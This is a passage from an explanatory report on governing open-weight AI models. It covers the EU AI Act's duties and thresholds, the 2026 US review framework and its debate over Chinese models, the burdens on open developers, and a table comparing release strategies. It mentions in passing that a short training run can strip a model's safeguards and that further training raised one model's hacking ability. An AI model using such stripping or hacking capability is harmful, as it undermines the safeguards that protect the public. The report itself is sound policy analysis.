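Another proposal is a community of AGIs with similar ethics that correct any member that starts to go wrong. Goertzel and Pitt compare it to Bitcoin, which stays reliable as long as most of the network follows the rules. They concede that it would fail if one AGI suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. The members would also need to understand each other's thinking, and OpenCog had not yet built the translation system meant for this. Public code would make it easy to start many AGIs, but some people would create forks with different ethics.

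Goertzel and Pitt admitted that none of their nine proposals was well understood. Fourteen years later, nobody seems to have run a test that could show whether any of them makes an AGI safer.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts many open-source models from paperwork but not from safety duties once they become very powerful. To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and share it, and the developer must publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. These are the main duties of companies and others that put general-purpose models on the European market:

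| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model's security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

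The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb for training computation, Marin's model and Apertus are below that threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion weights at a time, would cross it after about 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than Apertus used.

Many open-weight models, whatever their size, don't qualify for the exemption because of their licences. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission rules out licences that restrict commercial use or require a separate licence for certain uses, so Ergo's revenue threshold would probably disqualify it.

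The same guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. This spares universities and small companies heavy obligations when they fine-tune models. But someone who removes a model's safeguards with a short training run also doesn't take on a provider's duties.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its extra hacking ability came from further training. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but it has to recognise the danger first.

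### What Washington considered and declined

In the summer of 2026 the US government set up voluntary tests for the most capable closed models and left out American open-weight models. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, companies may let officials examine their strongest models as early as 30 days before launch, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*. On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for these reviews but did not intend to publish it. According to people who spoke to reporters, the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) both reported the exemption, and Xinhua added that open-weight models might face review later if their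 abilities jump.

The exemption makes sense if American open-weight models are well behind the closed ones, as Ergo still was in December. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so it needs testing beforehand more than a closed model of equal ability does.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials' plans to discourage American companies from using Chinese models through security warnings and limits on government purchasing. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that on 28 August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies. Work had reportedly stalled on a separate order to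 create a public-private body to supervise model releases.

Zhou (2026) confirms in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had not put the Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List by mid-October. People feared a listing because of allegations that these companies had trained their models on the outputs of American models, so the dispute was partly about copying and competition. Zhou sees the American response as a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against copying, and support for American open-weight models.

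### Uneven burdens and foreign laboratories

The same rule can be harder for open developers to follow than for closed ones. A company with a closed model can obey an order to shut it down or to report how customers misuse it, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't do either for other people's copies. This was one of the objections to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, and the governor later vetoed the bill.

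Safety testing is also a greater burden for small projects. Marin has ten full-time staff, so a month of specialist tests would take up a far larger share of its effort than of OpenAI's. Public institutes can do some of this work, as AISI and CAISI did when they tested Kimi K3.

The complaint is less accurate as a description of current law. The EU exempts most open-source developers from some of its paperwork, and under the American framework, only closed developers are asked to submit to tests. Some unequal treatment is also reasonable when an open release carries a risk that a closed one doesn't.

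The other common objection is that one country's limits don't apply to laboratories in another. Goertzel and Pitt raised it in 2012, predicting that if one nation slowed its AGI research, others would speed up to gain an advantage. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so the American framework doesn't cover them. A ban on Chinese models could keep American companies from using them, but it would do little to stop criminals from downloading them elsewhere. It would also take a tool away from American defenders, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 illustrates.

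Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that lawmakers could distinguish AGI from ordinary AI, since a workshop of about a dozen experts had failed to agree on a test. The EU's computation threshold avoids that problem. It applies to foreign developers who put a model on the European market, but developers with no business in Europe have little reason to fear a fine.

Still, very few companies can train a leading model, and most are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover nearly all of them. Z.ai and Moonshot have also shown that Chinese developers will take some precautions of their own, although neither gave up its plan to publish the weights.

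### Comparing the options

A project can combine several of these measures. It could filter its data from the start, publish its code as it goes, and withhold each checkpoint until an outside group has tested it. If the tests found a serious danger, the project could keep the weights private and offer structured access.

| Option | Robustness | Contributions | Academic access | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
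| Staged release | Selected testers can find faults before the public gets the model | Outsiders can work on the weights only after the hold | Full, but later | Delayed, and reduced only if the developer acts on the tests |
| Filtering the training data | Outsiders can still repair the code and study the model | Full, including during development | Full, except for work that needs the missing knowledge | Much lower for biology in small models, slightly lower for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
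| Safeguards meant to survive modification | Much the same as an ordinary open release | Full, unless they block harmless fine-tuning | Full, with the same exception | Uncertain, since no approach withstands every attack |
| Structured access | The developer can correct faults for everyone, but outsiders see less | Mostly reports and approved projects | Depends on the permissions, and the developer can withdraw it | Lower while the weights stay secret and the screening works |
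| Open code, safety tools and governance, with private weights | Good for code, weaker for faults in the model | Good for code, very limited for the model | Good for research on methods, poor for research on the model itself | Lower while the weights stay secret |
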